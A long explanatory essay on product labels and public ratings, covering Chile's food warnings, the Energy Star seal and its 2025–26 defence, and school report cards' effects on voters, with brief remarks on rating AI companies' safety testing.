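Chile began requiring warning labels on packaged food in June 2016. At first, a solid food needed one if it had more than 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 kilocalories per 100 grams, and the limits tightened in 2018 and 2019. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied the first stage for breakfast cereal. It used the 2015 to 2018 purchases of 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, the country's largest food retailer, and the nutrition tables of 94 cereals from before and after the law.

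Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26.4 per cent relative to cereals without one, and the gap lasted to the end of the data. The figure reflects switching between the two groups, but it exaggerates how far sales of the labelled cereals fell, because each switch also adds a sale to the unlabelled group.

The warnings had the most effect where people learned something new from them. Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where there were no such labels, to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal. Their guesses about sugar were fairly good, but their guesses about calories bore little relation to the actual amounts. Sales of cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories fell by about 40 per cent relative to unlabelled ones and did not recover. Sales of cereals already known to be high in calories dipped but returned to normal within about six months.

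Meanwhile, producers changed their recipes. Of the 27 cereals that had exceeded the sugar limit, nine fell below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Of the 55 that had exceeded the calorie limit, 13 no longer exceeded it, and eight of those were right at the limit. Average sugar content fell by 11.5 per cent and average calorie content by 2.8 per cent. These averages weight each cereal by its sales before the law, so they reflect changes in recipes but not in what people bought.

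To compare the two routes, Barahona and colleagues modelled the market with different responses allowed. When customers could switch cereals but producers could not respond, the warnings were worth 27 cents a year to the average customer, counting health, taste and money. When producers could also change their prices, they charged more for unlabelled cereals, and the gain fell to 25 cents. When they could change their recipes as well, the gain rose to 46 cents, or 1.8 per cent of cereal spending. Reformulation added almost as much as switching, even though the new recipes cost more to make. The exact split depends on the model's assumptions, in particular that the new cereals tasted the same as the old ones.

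The best limit also depends on whether the government wants only to inform shoppers or also to get producers to change their products. In a simplified version of the model that covered only sugar, a limit of 16.5 grams was best if producers changed nothing, because dividing the existing cereals at that point gave shoppers the most information. When producers could respond, the best limit was 8.5 grams, which led them to remove more sugar and made the gain to consumers 20 per cent larger.

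*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the whole supermarket and showed that cereal had been a favourable case. The sugar in customers' purchases fell by 9 per cent, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams per dollar spent, and calories fell by 6 per cent. When the researchers recalculated the purchases as if every product had kept its 2016 recipe, sugar still fell, because customers had switched products. It fell further with the actual recipes, so reformulation also contributed.

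Shoppers rarely switched from one kind of food to another. They moved from labelled to unlabelled cereal, but not to eggs or fruit, and cereal made up 9.9 per cent of breakfast spending both before and after the law. Within soft drinks, the gap between labelled and unlabelled products was only about 10 per cent, probably because people already knew which drinks were high in sugar. There was no clear effect for sweets. In food categories that made up 59 per cent of spending, virtually every product or virtually none had a warning, so the warnings gave shoppers almost no help in choosing between brands.

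Reformulation varied even more. Producers brought nearly every yogurt that had been over the sugar limit below it, compared with about 5 per cent of biscuits. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar also gives a biscuit bulk, and without it the biscuit may crumble. By 2021, after the limits had tightened, producers had reformulated drinks and yogurts to meet the new limits but had changed most other solid foods much less. The researchers found little sign that producers had replaced one unhealthy ingredient with more of another.

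The main weakness of this evidence is the lack of a comparison group, since the law covered the entire country at once. The law also banned the sale of labelled products in schools and restricted advertising to children under 14, so the labels may not account for all of the fall in sugar. Reformulation is easier to attribute to the labels, because it is hard to explain otherwise why producers would adjust recipes to fall just under a legal limit and adjust them again when the limit changed.

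### Whether refrigerator buyers use the Energy Star seal

American refrigerators can carry both a detailed label and a simple seal. The yellow EnergyGuide label, compulsory under a programme that dates from 1979, gives a model's electricity use and estimated annual running cost. Energy Star, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1992, is a voluntary seal for models that beat the federal minimum standard by a set percentage. A buyer who has read the yellow label learns nothing more about energy from the seal.

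Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used sales records from a large American retailer to find out whether buyers relied on the EPA's Energy Star seal or on running costs. Electricity prices vary by county, so buyers who work out running costs should favour efficient models more strongly where power is expensive. In 2008 the EPA raised its requirement, which took the seal away from 1,278 of the 2,524 models on the market. Buyers who rely on the seal should have lost interest in those models, even though their efficiency had not changed.

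Houde used patterns like these to estimate how many buyers in each income group used each kind of information. The last column of the table shows what the seal was worth to buyers who relied on it, beyond the expected energy savings.

| Household income | Relied on energy costs | Relied on the seal | Used neither | Extra value of the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
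| $50,000 to $99,999 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The average refrigerator cost about $1,300, so some buyers would apparently pay a third of the price for the seal. They may have enjoyed doing something for the environment, or taken the seal as a sign that the refrigerator was better made. The shares of buyers come from a statistical model rather than a survey, and a simpler model that treats all buyers alike gives the seal a value of $30 to $57. Under both models, though, buyers treat the seal as more than a summary of the yellow label.

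Relying on the Energy Star seal is not necessarily good for buyers. The seal is a useful shortcut for some, but others might have read the running costs if there had been no seal. In Houde's simulation, consumers would have been a few dollars better off without Energy Star. However, the simulation kept the range of refrigerators fixed, so it left out any improvements the seal may have led producers to make.

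Survey experiments have produced more favorable results for the Energy Star seal. In *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, Newell and Siikamäki (2014) randomly assigned households to see different labels and had them make choices. Simple information about how much money an appliance would save did the most to guide people towards cost-efficient decisions. But people who saw the EnergyGuide label alone undervalued energy savings by about a third. Adding the Energy Star seal, or a letter grade like the European Union's, moved their choices substantially towards efficiency.

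Whether that corrected or created a mistake depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a person marks down money that arrives a year later. The one-third figure assumes a rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, people who saw the seal or the letter grade came close to minimising their total costs, according to Resources' *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior*. Most people in the study were more impatient, and at their own discount rates the same choices overvalued energy savings by about 35 per cent. The seal led them to buy the refrigerator a patient person would have bought, which helps the climate but may not be what they wanted.

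### Products that stop at the threshold

Manufacturers responded to the Energy Star requirement much as Chile's cereal makers responded to the sugar limit. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of refrigerators on the American market from 2003 to 2010. The models formed two clusters, one at the federal minimum and one at the Energy Star requirement. The EPA raised the requirement from 10 per cent better than the minimum to 15 per cent in 2004 and 20 per cent in 2008, and the upper cluster moved with it. The agency usually announced a change a year ahead, and manufacturers were selling models that met the new requirement before it took effect. They dropped the old ones soon afterwards.

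Very few models went beyond the requirement, probably because the seal gave no credit for exceeding it. Houde also raises the possibility that manufacturers held back their best technology so that the EPA would not see how much stricter the requirement could be. The seal also let manufacturers charge between 1 and 6 per cent more for certified refrigerators.

The two clusters appear in figures that manufacturers reported themselves. For most of the programme's history, manufacturers could certify a product by sending the EPA a list. In 2010, after a government investigation found the process too lenient, the EPA moved towards independent testing, which manufacturers opposed as a burden. Without outside checks, reported figures can cluster at a threshold even when the products haven't changed, as probably happened with some Los Angeles restaurants.

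The European Union uses a grade instead of a seal, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep improving their products after they pass the first threshold. The original energy label ran from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, and in time most new models of some appliances were in those top classes. A refrigerator marked A+ sounded excellent but could be among the least efficient on sale. In 2021 the EU began replacing the scale with a stricter one from A to G, under which an appliance could move from A+++ to C with no change in the electricity it used. The EU left the new top class almost empty to give manufacturers something to aim for.

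That kind of reset is awkward for manufacturers and confusing for customers, but it once again showed differences between products that the old grades had stopped showing. Los Angeles County has never made such a drastic change to its restaurant grades. The EPA achieves something similar with less disruption by raising the requirement for its seal, since losing a seal looks less bad for a model than dropping from an A to a C.

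### Improvements that buyers do not notice

Someone who bought the same brand of yogurt in Chile throughout 2016 may have ended the year eating less sugar because the producer had changed the recipe. If the change came in time, the pot never carried a warning, and the customer had no reason to connect the yogurt with the law. The Chilean shoppers Barahona and colleagues interviewed did not seem to realise that producers were adjusting products to stay within the limits. In Mettler's terms, this part of the benefit is submerged. It is also small for each person, worth 46 cents in the case of cereal, so few shoppers would write to a legislator about it even if they all knew.

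In the cereal model, producers' average profits barely changed, but some firms gained around 10 per cent while others lost more than 20 per cent. The firms that lost most made cereals that people had wrongly believed to be healthy. Barahona and colleagues think this may explain why some firms opposed the law so strongly. The firms that gained had a reason to support it, although their packets carried no label showing that the cereal had passed a test.

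A seal spreads as producers improve their products to earn it, while a warning disappears from products that are reformulated to avoid it. As refrigerators improved, more of them carried the Energy Star logo. Even the large share of buyers who ignored the logo could have learned to recognise it, and manufacturers who charged more for certified models had a commercial reason to want it kept. A seal is probably the better choice for an issuer that hopes others will defend its label, even where a warning would change purchases more.

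Improvements that shoppers don't notice are also easy to lose. In Chile, reformulating cereals to avoid a warning raised the cost of making them by about 4 per cent of the average cereal price. If the government abolished the warnings, producers would have a reason to return to the old recipes, and shoppers who had not noticed the drop in sugar would probably not notice its return.

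## How published ratings and visible services affect voters

A shopper can follow a label for years without it affecting how they vote. Defending a public programme takes political action, such as voting for it, agreeing to pay for it or complaining when a politician proposes to cut it. Most of the evidence on whether public ratings lead to such action comes from American schools. Every state has published yearly report cards on its schools since the early 2000s, and voters elect nearly all the members of the boards that run the schools. In some states, voters also decide on school taxes.

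A bad rating could turn voters against the officials in charge of a school or make them less willing to pay for it. It could also lead them to value the testing that revealed the problem. For grades to protect AI safeguards, people would have to value the testing, not just be angry about the results.

### Failing schools and turnout in North Carolina

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils and publish whether each school had made "adequate yearly progress". To pass, a school needed enough pupils to reach a set standard, both overall and within each large enough group, such as pupils from poor families. One group could therefore fail the whole school, although groups that had improved or come close could be exempted. Residents could learn the result from official letters, a website or word of mouth.

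John Holbein, then a doctoral candidate at Duke University, studied how voters in North Carolina school board races from 2004 to 2012 responded to these failing labels. Duke Today's *‘No Child Left Behind’ Leaves Some Voters Behind* describes the study as the first to link large-scale school records with individuals' voting behaviour.

Turnout was 8 per cent lower around failing schools than around passing ones, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the label reduced turnout. Where parents take little part in local life, the schools may be worse and fewer people may vote.

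Holbein therefore used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff. Suppose a school passes if 70 per cent of its pupils reach the standard. A school at 69.5 per cent is about as good as one at 70.5 per cent, and a few pupils having a bad morning could have reversed their positions, but only the first is labelled failing. If turnout jumps at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause. Holbein also compared the same schools in years when they narrowly failed and years when they narrowly passed.

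Voting records did not show which school served an address, so Holbein matched voters to the nearest one. The Act's rules were so complicated that his measure of a school's distance from the cutoff predicted its actual result only about 80 per cent of the time. He corrected for the remaining cases much as medical researchers allow for patients who do not take their assigned drug.

In one study, a failing label on a nearby school raised turnout in the next school board election by 5 to 8 percentage points. A visit from a canvasser typically raises turnout more, while phone calls and leaflets raise it less. Residents seem to have reacted to the label itself as a warning, since the schools on either side of the cutoff hardly differed.

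The increase in turnout came mostly from people who already voted. Turnout rose by 4.6 points among people who had voted in the previous school board election and by 0.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those who had not. Both figures are below the overall estimate of 5 to 8 points, so they are better evidence of who responded than of how strongly.

The elections also became more competitive. When about six more elementary schools in a district failed, one or two more candidates ran for the board and winning margins narrowed by one to three points. In Wake County, where 80 per cent of schools failed in 2008, nine people ran for four seats. One of them, Christopher Malone, said he was running because "we have too many failing schools", and he later joined the board.

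About 16 more families moved their children out of a narrowly failing school in the following year than out of a narrowly passing one. That is a little under 1 per cent of an average school's pupils, but Holbein estimated that the school lost about $54,000 in funding as a result. White and affluent families were the most likely to leave. The Act's supporters had wanted to give poor families more power over their schools, but its labels mainly prompted action by people who already had some power.

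### School boards and school taxes in Ohio

Officials do not necessarily lose their jobs when turnout rises. In *Do School Report Cards Produce Accountability Through the Ballot Box?*, Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2016) found little evidence that poor state or federal ratings in Ohio affected school board turnover, sitting members' vote share or how long superintendents kept their posts.

Ohio's voters also decide directly on local school taxes, called levies, and here the ratings did matter. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2015), in *No Child Left Behind's school performance metrics*, examined every school levy vote from 2003 to 2012. A district that failed to make adequate yearly progress was about 10 per cent less likely to pass a levy. The same district found it easier to raise money in years when it met the standard. Its status often changed because officials had altered the calculation,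 without a matching change in teaching quality, so voters must have been reacting to the label.

The label was a poor guide to teaching because it depended mainly on how many pupils reached a fixed standard, and much less on how much they had learned. If a district's pupils started two years behind and made up half a year by the summer, most would still miss the standard and the district could fail, while a neighbour whose pupils started ahead and learned very little could pass. Kogan and colleagues found that 70 per cent of Ohio's "failing" districts were average or better in how much their pupils learned. *Performance Federalism and Local Democracy* (2016) adds that the lost votes fell disproportionately on poor communities. The law was intended to help pupils who were behind, but the lost votes made it harder to pay for their schools.

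Something similar happened when officials made a grading scale stricter. In 2009, 97 per cent of New York City's public schools had an A or a B, and the city raised its standards the next year. Parents became less satisfied with schools whose grades had fallen, even though pupils' results there had improved. After a change to Florida's scale, donations fell at schools that received lower grades. Correcting an inflated scale, as Los Angeles County did with its restaurant grades, may therefore hurt institutions whose performance has not declined.

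### Why board members often escaped blame

Research from two more states helps explain why ratings affect some elections but not others. Barrows (2015), in *Performance Information and Retrospective Voting*, used the cutoffs between Florida's A to F school grades to study support for sitting board members. Payson (2016), in *When Are Local Incumbents Held Accountable for Government Performance?*, followed test scores and board elections in California.

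| State | What voters could see | What it affected | Where there was no clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Failing label on a nearby school | Turnout, number of candidates, winning margins | Turnout among people who had not voted last time |
| Ohio | State and federal ratings of the district | Votes on school taxes | Board turnover, sitting members' vote share |
| Florida | School grades from A to F | Support for sitting members when a school got an A instead of a B, in three of five election cycles | Other grade cutoffs, and the other two cycles |
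| California | District test scores | Re-election of sitting members in presidential election years | Midterm and odd-numbered years |

One reason for the difference is that voters need a way to act on a rating. They can vote yes or no on a school levy, but to remove a board member they need an opponent to vote for, and often there isn't one. In *High Turnover with Low Accountability* (2025), Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz found that nearly half of school board races in 16 states were uncontested, and that sitting members who ran again won more than 80 per cent of the time. In a typical election cycle, 53 per cent of members were replaced, largely because so many retired. Turnover was only weakly related to how much pupils learned. According to Education Next's *When School Board Elections Lose Their Voice*, the data run from 2002 to 2017, which covers most of the No Child Left Behind period.

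The timing of elections also matters. In California, about 32 per cent of voters took part in school board elections held in presidential years, compared with 25 per cent in midterm years and under 15 per cent in odd-numbered years. Payson compared districts where test scores had improved much more than average with districts where they had improved much less (one standard deviation above and below the mean). In presidential years, board members in the first group were re-elected at a rate 8 per cent higher. Payson suggests that ordinary residents judge a board by test scores, while teachers and their unions, who have more influence when turnout is low, have different concerns. Ohio holds its board elections only in odd-numbered years, which would help to explain why ratings made so little difference there.

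Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though. An A helped Florida board members in three election cycles, two of which were midterms (2006 and 2014), but it made no difference in 2012, a presidential year. Florida's grade calculations caused public disputes in 2010, when school superintendents questioned the test results, and in 2012, when officials lowered the pass mark and later corrected hundreds of grades. Barrows concluded that voters ignore a rating when they do not trust its source. He also thought that an A was easier to understand and remember than a B or a C, which would explain why only the top cutoff mattered.

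Voters also forget ratings over time. In Ohio, ratings affected levy votes most in November, soon after the report cards came out, and had no effect after a year. Kogan (2023) proposes publishing ratings close to school board elections, holding those elections in November of even-numbered years, and printing each district's rating on the ballot. He would also base ratings more on pupils' progress than on how many reach a fixed standard. This last change is probably the most important, because a misleading rating would do more damage if every voter saw it on the ballot.

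### Telling people about hidden tax breaks

School ratings cover a service that people already know about. Matt Guardino, a political scientist at Providence College, and Suzanne Mettler, who coined the term "submerged state", tested what happens when people learn about policies they had barely noticed. In February 2008, they surveyed 526 American adults about three tax breaks. They presented two of them, the mortgage interest deduction and a credit for retirement savings, as mainly helping people with high incomes. The third, the earned income tax credit, helps low-paid workers.

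One group gave their opinions, answered questions about sports and entertainment, then read two sentences on each policy's purpose and gave their opinions again. Another group did the same but also learned which income groups gained most. Guardino and Mettler scored the answers from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly favour) and counted "don't know" as 2.

Learning the purpose of a policy raised average support by 0.26 points for the mortgage deduction and 0.24 for the retirement credit. When people also learned that the rich gained most, support fell by 0.72 and 0.48 points respectively. The change was greatest among people with low incomes, a group of about 60, whose opposition to the mortgage deduction rose from 6.8 per cent to 57.6 per cent. People with high incomes showed no clear change.

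Self-interest explains much of this, but not all of it. People with high incomes became more supportive of the earned income tax credit when they learned that it mainly helped people with low incomes. They stood to gain nothing from it, so presumably some of them thought it was fair.

Ashok and Huber (2019), in *Do Means of Program Delivery and Distributional Consequences Affect Policy Support?*, raised several objections to the experiment. Everyone who answered the questions twice received information in between, so there was no way to tell how much opinions would have changed without it. Many of the changes also seemed to come from people who had first answered "don't know". Someone who moves from "don't know" to "oppose somewhat" scores a full point lower but may have disliked the policy all along. The political scientists Faricy and Ellis dealt with these problems by giving different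 information to separate groups, and they also found that support fell when people learned that the wealthy gained most.

Ashok and Huber also objected that merely raising the question of who benefits might change people's opinions, whatever the answer. In their own experiment, with about 3,300 people, everyone who was asked about the mortgage deduction learned something about who gained from it. Some read that better-off households got about twice as much in dollars, while others read that less well-off households got about twice as much as a share of their income. Both can be true. If a household earning $40,000 saves $1,000 and one earning $160,000 saves $2,000, the richer household saves twice as much money, but the poorer one saves twice as large a share of its income (2.5 per cent compared with 1.25 per cent).

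Which version people read made no meaningful difference to their support for the deduction. People who read the dollar version understood that the policy favoured the wealthy, yet on average they wanted its benefits increased. For unemployment insurance, the version that stressed help for low earners raised support by 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

These results conflict less with Guardino and Mettler's than they seem to. Ashok and Huber asked whether benefits should go up or down, not whether people favoured the policy at all. Every group in their main experiment learned something about who gained, so the experiment could not show whether both versions had lowered support. It does show that people can learn an unflattering fact about a popular policy and still want more of it.

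Ashok and Huber also found reason to doubt that people prefer visible government help. They described two new programmes, one for the nutrition of newborns and their mothers and one for job training. Support was slightly higher when the help came as a tax credit than when the government paid it directly, although for the nutrition programme the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People believed, among other things, that a tax credit would cost the government less.

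### Photographs of finished repairs in Boston

Residents of Boston could use a phone app called Citizen's Connect to report potholes, graffiti and broken street lights. At first, the app told them only that the city had closed their case. From September 2014, city workers could also send a photograph of the finished repair or of the people who had done it. *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2017) used this change to study what happens when a government shows people the work it does. Its main analysis covered 21,786 users over about two years.

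A later version of *Surfacing the Submerged State* (2020) reports that users who received photographs submitted 60 per cent more requests over the next 13 months than users who did not, and in 38 per cent more categories. The increase remained statistically significant for 11 months. It was greatest among people whose earlier requests the city had handled at least moderately well, so the photographs probably worked best as proof of an already decent service.

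This was not a randomised experiment, since users received a photograph only after reporting a problem to a crew that happened to take one. Buell and colleagues compared each user's behaviour before and after the first photograph, which removes lasting differences between keen and occasional users. But someone who had just moved to a street full of potholes would have sent more reports for a while, giving them more chances to receive a photograph. Some of the 60 per cent may come from bursts of activity like this.

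A second study, by Buell and colleagues, randomly assigned 125 people, with an average age of 23, to see one of three versions of a website about repairs in Boston. The first gave only the total numbers of new, completed and outstanding requests. The second added a map of requests opened or closed the day before, and people who saw it were 14 per cent more trusting of government and 12 per cent more supportive than those who saw only the totals. The third also mapped the large backlog of unfinished work, and people who saw it were neither more nor less trusting than those who saw no map. But with only about 40 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

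More requests do not necessarily mean more political support. A resident might report a second pothole because the first report worked, and still vote to cut the public works budget. In INFORMS's *Show Me, Don't Tell Me* (2021), Buell attributes the additional requests to people seeing more effort by the city and feeling that getting in touch made a difference. Both reasons depend on the resident having asked for something and got it, whereas someone who uses an AI model has not asked for a safety test.

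### Support for the inspector

Only one of these experiments included inspections in what it showed people. In another part of the 2017 draft, Buell and colleagues had 554 Americans watch one of two five-minute videos. One showed the growth of an imaginary place called Anytown, whose government builds roads and schools, makes businesses pollute less and requires restaurant inspections. The other was an excerpt from the computer game Myst.

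People who watched the film Anytown trusted government more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and their support for keeping government programmes and for paying higher taxes rose by similar amounts. They also thought that government wasted less money, but they were no more willing to give up part of a possible $100 prize as a voluntary tax payment. They answered the questions straight after the film, in which inspections play a small part and a narrator credits the government with nearly everything. The result suggests that a popular picture of government can include inspections, but it cannot show that the inspections made the picture popular.

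The school studies measured reactions to the schools and the people running them. Holbein found that more people voted and races were closer after a failing label, and Kogan and colleagues found that the schools received less money. Neither study measured whether residents wanted to keep the tests, knew who had set the standard or would have objected if the ratings had stopped. An Ohio voter could reject a school tax because of a federal label without feeling any loyalty to the officials who issued it.

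A bad grade for an AI company could have the same result. It might make people angry with the company, or distrustful of AI companies in general, without winning the issuer any supporters. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same grade but tell only one group who issued it. Some months later, they could tell both groups that the issuer was about to lose its funding and count how many people in each signed a petition to save it.

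## How Energy Star acquired defenders

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to end Energy Star. More than 1,000 companies and organisations signed a letter asking it not to, and in January 2026 Congress guaranteed the programme a minimum budget for the first time. Without a comparison group, nobody can be sure what would have happened to a less familiar label, but the episode shows who defended Energy Star and how much of the programme they managed to keep.

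### From a staff meeting to a spending law

On 5 May 2025 Paul Gunning, who directed the EPA office that included Energy Star, told staff that the agency was eliminating the programme along with all climate work that the law did not require. *E.P.A. Plans to Shut Down the Energy Star Program* (Friedman and Elliott, 2025) reported this from a recording of the meeting. President Trump had tried to end the programme's funding in his first term, arguing that private companies could run it. Lawmakers from both parties had objected that this might lower its standards.

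Businesses began defending the programme before Gunning spoke. In March 2025, dozens of companies and trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, praising Energy Star as an effective "non-regulatory program". The letter with more than 1,000 signers followed in April. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance to Save Energy and the U.S. Green Building Council, organised it, according to NPR's *The Trump administration seeks to eliminate or privatize the Energy Star program*. Groups like these employ people in Washington to hear about such plans early, while someone who had bought a certified dishwasher would have had to learn of this one from a newspaper in May.

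The president's budget for 2026 proposed no money for the EPA office that ran Energy Star. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that gave the programme $36 million, E&E News reported in *Senate appropriators push back on Trump’s Energy Star plans*. Negotiators from the two chambers later settled on a lower figure, and Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026. It directs the EPA to spend "not less than $33,024,000" on Energy Star, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). Utility Dive reported that Congress had never before set a binding annual minimum for the programme.

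The final votes were 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, but they are weak evidence of support for Energy Star because members were voting on a package that funded several departments. Energy Star's share was less than half of one per cent of the EPA's $8.8 billion. The package also rejected most of the White House's proposed cuts to the EPA. Reilly, Willson and colleagues (2026), in *Appropriators spare EPA energy and conservation programs*, put the overall reduction at roughly 4 per cent and noted that a similar label for water-saving products survived too. Energy Star might therefore have kept most of its money without any campaign.

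The guaranteed minimum is better evidence that the campaign worked, because lawmakers did more than leave the programme alone. They were also willing to stop funding other energy programmes. The same package gave no money to the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, according to BCSE's *A Brief Guide to FY2026 Appropriations*.

### How other rules came to depend on the seal

At first Energy Star covered only computers and monitors. In 1993 President Clinton's Executive Order 12845 told federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star requirements, which gave manufacturers a very large customer for them before most shoppers had heard of the seal. The programme added new homes and commercial buildings in 1995 and factories in 2006. It now covers more than 70 kinds of product. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress wrote Energy Star into law and required federal agencies, in most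 cases, to buy certified products or others that the government had designated as efficient.

Many gas and electricity companies pay rebates to customers who buy efficient equipment. Utilities also use the Energy Star seal to decide which models qualify. Energy Star (2025) publishes a guide for rebate planners that lists the seal's requirements. A gas furnace, for example, has to turn at least 95 per cent of the energy in its fuel into heat over a year in the northern states, or 90 per cent in the South. A utility that requires the seal doesn't have to write its own standard or test any furnaces. The guide also lists the dates when stricter requirements take effect, so planners can change their rebates at the same time.

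Tax law also gave builders a reason to want the label. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a builder could claim a tax credit of $2,500 for a typical certified single-family house. Congress then passed a tax law that scheduled the credit to end for homes acquired after 30 June 2026. Six months later it guaranteed Energy Star's budget, so a label can evidently keep its funding and still lose one of the benefits that made businesses want it.

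Energy Star is probably most closely tied to building rules. It includes a free online tool called Portfolio Manager, where owners record their buildings' energy and water use. Many cities require owners of large buildings to report these figures, often through the same tool. New York City's Local Law 33 of 2018 also requires large buildings to post a letter grade near the entrance. The city bases the grade on the building's Energy Star score, which rates it from 1 to 100 relative to similar buildings. A score of 85 or more earns an A. If the federal government shut down Portfolio Manager, the city would have to find another way to measure every building or stop issuing the grades.

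### Who acted and what they stood to lose

The table lists the main groups and their stakes. The figures for homes and buildings come from a letter that ASHRAE (2026), a society of heating and cooling engineers, and 29 other organisations sent to congressional leaders in April 2026.

| Group | What it stood to lose | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | A mark that lets them charge more, and the money they had spent designing products to earn it | Wrote to the EPA in March 2025 and lobbied Congress |
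| Home builders | A selling point for some 320,000 homes built in 2024, over a fifth of all housing starts | Signed the April 2025 letter |
| Property owners | Portfolio Manager, which tracks more than 330,000 commercial buildings | Lobbied for the programme and monitored its transfer |
| Cities and other local governments | The data behind their energy rules | Signed the April 2025 letter |
| Utilities | A ready-made list of products for rebates | Little visible role, though regional energy-efficiency groups signed the 2026 letter |
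| Testing companies | Fees for certifying products | UL Solutions and NSF signed the 2026 letter |

Property owners probably had the most to lose. A manufacturer without the seal could still advertise a low running cost, but an owner whose city requires a Portfolio Manager report can't switch to another tool. BOMA International's *BOMA Statement on the DOE-EPA Energy Star Transition Plan* (2026), from an association of building owners and managers, stresses that owners depend on the tool to meet local requirements. Some property technology companies were worried enough in 2025 to offer to store clients' data in case the government's copy disappeared.

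The property industry also had unusually good access. Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) pointed out Trump's longstanding ties to real estate and construction. Which group's support was decisive is hard to say. The building owners credited Mike Simpson and Susan Collins, the Republicans who chaired the House subcommittee and Senate committee responsible for the money. *ENERGY STAR Program Gets EPA Funding for FY2026*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, credited the association's own advocacy, though trade associations have a strong incentive to tell their members that lobbying works.

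Some signers of the 2026 letter came from outside the appliance industry. The Corn Refiners Association signed, presumably because Energy Star also certifies factories. Over three decades, the EPA had extended the programme to homes, offices and industrial plants, which meant that more industries would object if it closed.

### Whether shoppers mattered

According to the government, almost 90 per cent of Americans recognise the Energy Star logo. Yet news accounts of the fight describe letters from businesses, local governments and advocacy groups, and hardly mention shoppers. Michigan Public reported that most Americans probably hadn't noticed any change, because previously approved products were still in stores. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, signed the 2026 letter, which is the clearest sign of consumers acting for themselves.

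Shoppers mattered more as a reason for businesses to care about Energy Star. Manufacturers can charge extra for certified refrigerators, as Houde found, only because some buyers look for the logo. An EPA spokesperson criticized Energy Star as "essentially a government-sponsored advertising regime", which is also a fair account of why manufacturers wanted to keep it. Logo recognition explains less of the support from property owners, who would need Portfolio Manager even if no shopper had ever seen the logo.

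Consumers' savings also gave the lobbyists a good argument. Paula Glover, the president of the Alliance to Save Energy, said that the programme cost $32 million a year and took $40 billion off utility bills, so ending it would contradict the administration's promise to reduce household costs. Lawmakers may also have worried about how voters would react, though the Republicans who saved Energy Star seemed reluctant to discuss it afterwards. Neither Simpson nor Collins answered NPR's questions about it. Politicians usually claim credit for things they expect voters to reward, so their silence suggests that they expected little gratitude from shoppers, or that they did not want to embarrass the president.

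The programme's earlier budgets also suggest that its defenders were much better at fighting abolition than gradual cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA's spending on Energy Star fell from $44.2 million in 2015 to $32.1 million in 2024, a drop of 27 per cent even before inflation. Spending fell under presidents of both parties, and neither the familiar logo nor the businesses that rallied in 2025 had stopped the decline.

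### The case for a private seal

Critics of Energy Star can still support telling shoppers about energy use. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, called the information very valuable but doubted that providing it was the government's job. She argued that if the government stopped and people found the information useful, a private company would provide it, and gave Consumer Reports as an example of private ratings that already guide buyers. Zeldin told Congress that several organisations had approached the EPA about taking over the programme, though the agency did not name them.

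The case for privatising Energy Star is stronger than it may appear, because private companies already do much of the work. Since 2011, independent laboratories have had to test a product before it can carry the seal. They also retest some certified models every year, at least half of them chosen at random, and manufacturers pay for the retesting. Privatisation would mainly change who owns the logo and who decides how efficient a product must be.

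Zeldin also doubted the official figures for how much the programme saves, including $42 billion in utility bills in 2020. EPA staff had published five pages of notes on the calculation, but any such figure depends on a guess about what people would have bought without the label. The label saved nothing for a household that would have bought an efficient refrigerator anyway. A tenth of the official figure would still be over 100 times the programme's federal budget, although the extra that buyers paid for certified products would have to be subtracted from the savings.

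The main practical objection to a private seal is that its owner would probably charge companies to take part, whereas the government has paid the cost of running the programme. Sapna Gheewala Dowla of the Alliance to Save Energy warned that fees could shut out small manufacturers, local builders and public bodies with tight budgets. A private issuer funded by fees would also lose customers whenever it made the seal harder to earn. Cities and utilities would have to decide whether to write a private company's seal into their rules, and which one to use if several companies launched rival seals.

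UL Solutions and NSF, the product certifiers best placed to run a private scheme, signed the 2026 letter asking Congress to fund Energy Star instead. Consumer Reports, which critics had cited as an example of a private scheme, also signed. Perhaps testing companies get more work from one government seal that everyone uses than they would from several competing private ones.

### What the guaranteed money did not protect

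Less than six weeks after Trump signed the spending law, the EPA gave up control of Energy Star. Under an agreement of 3 March 2026, the Energy Department became the lead agency and was to take over the programme's partnership agreements, trademarks and databases. Congress did not have to approve the change, because the 2005 law had left the division of work to agreements between the two agencies (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The agreement lasts ten years, but either agency can leave with a year's notice.

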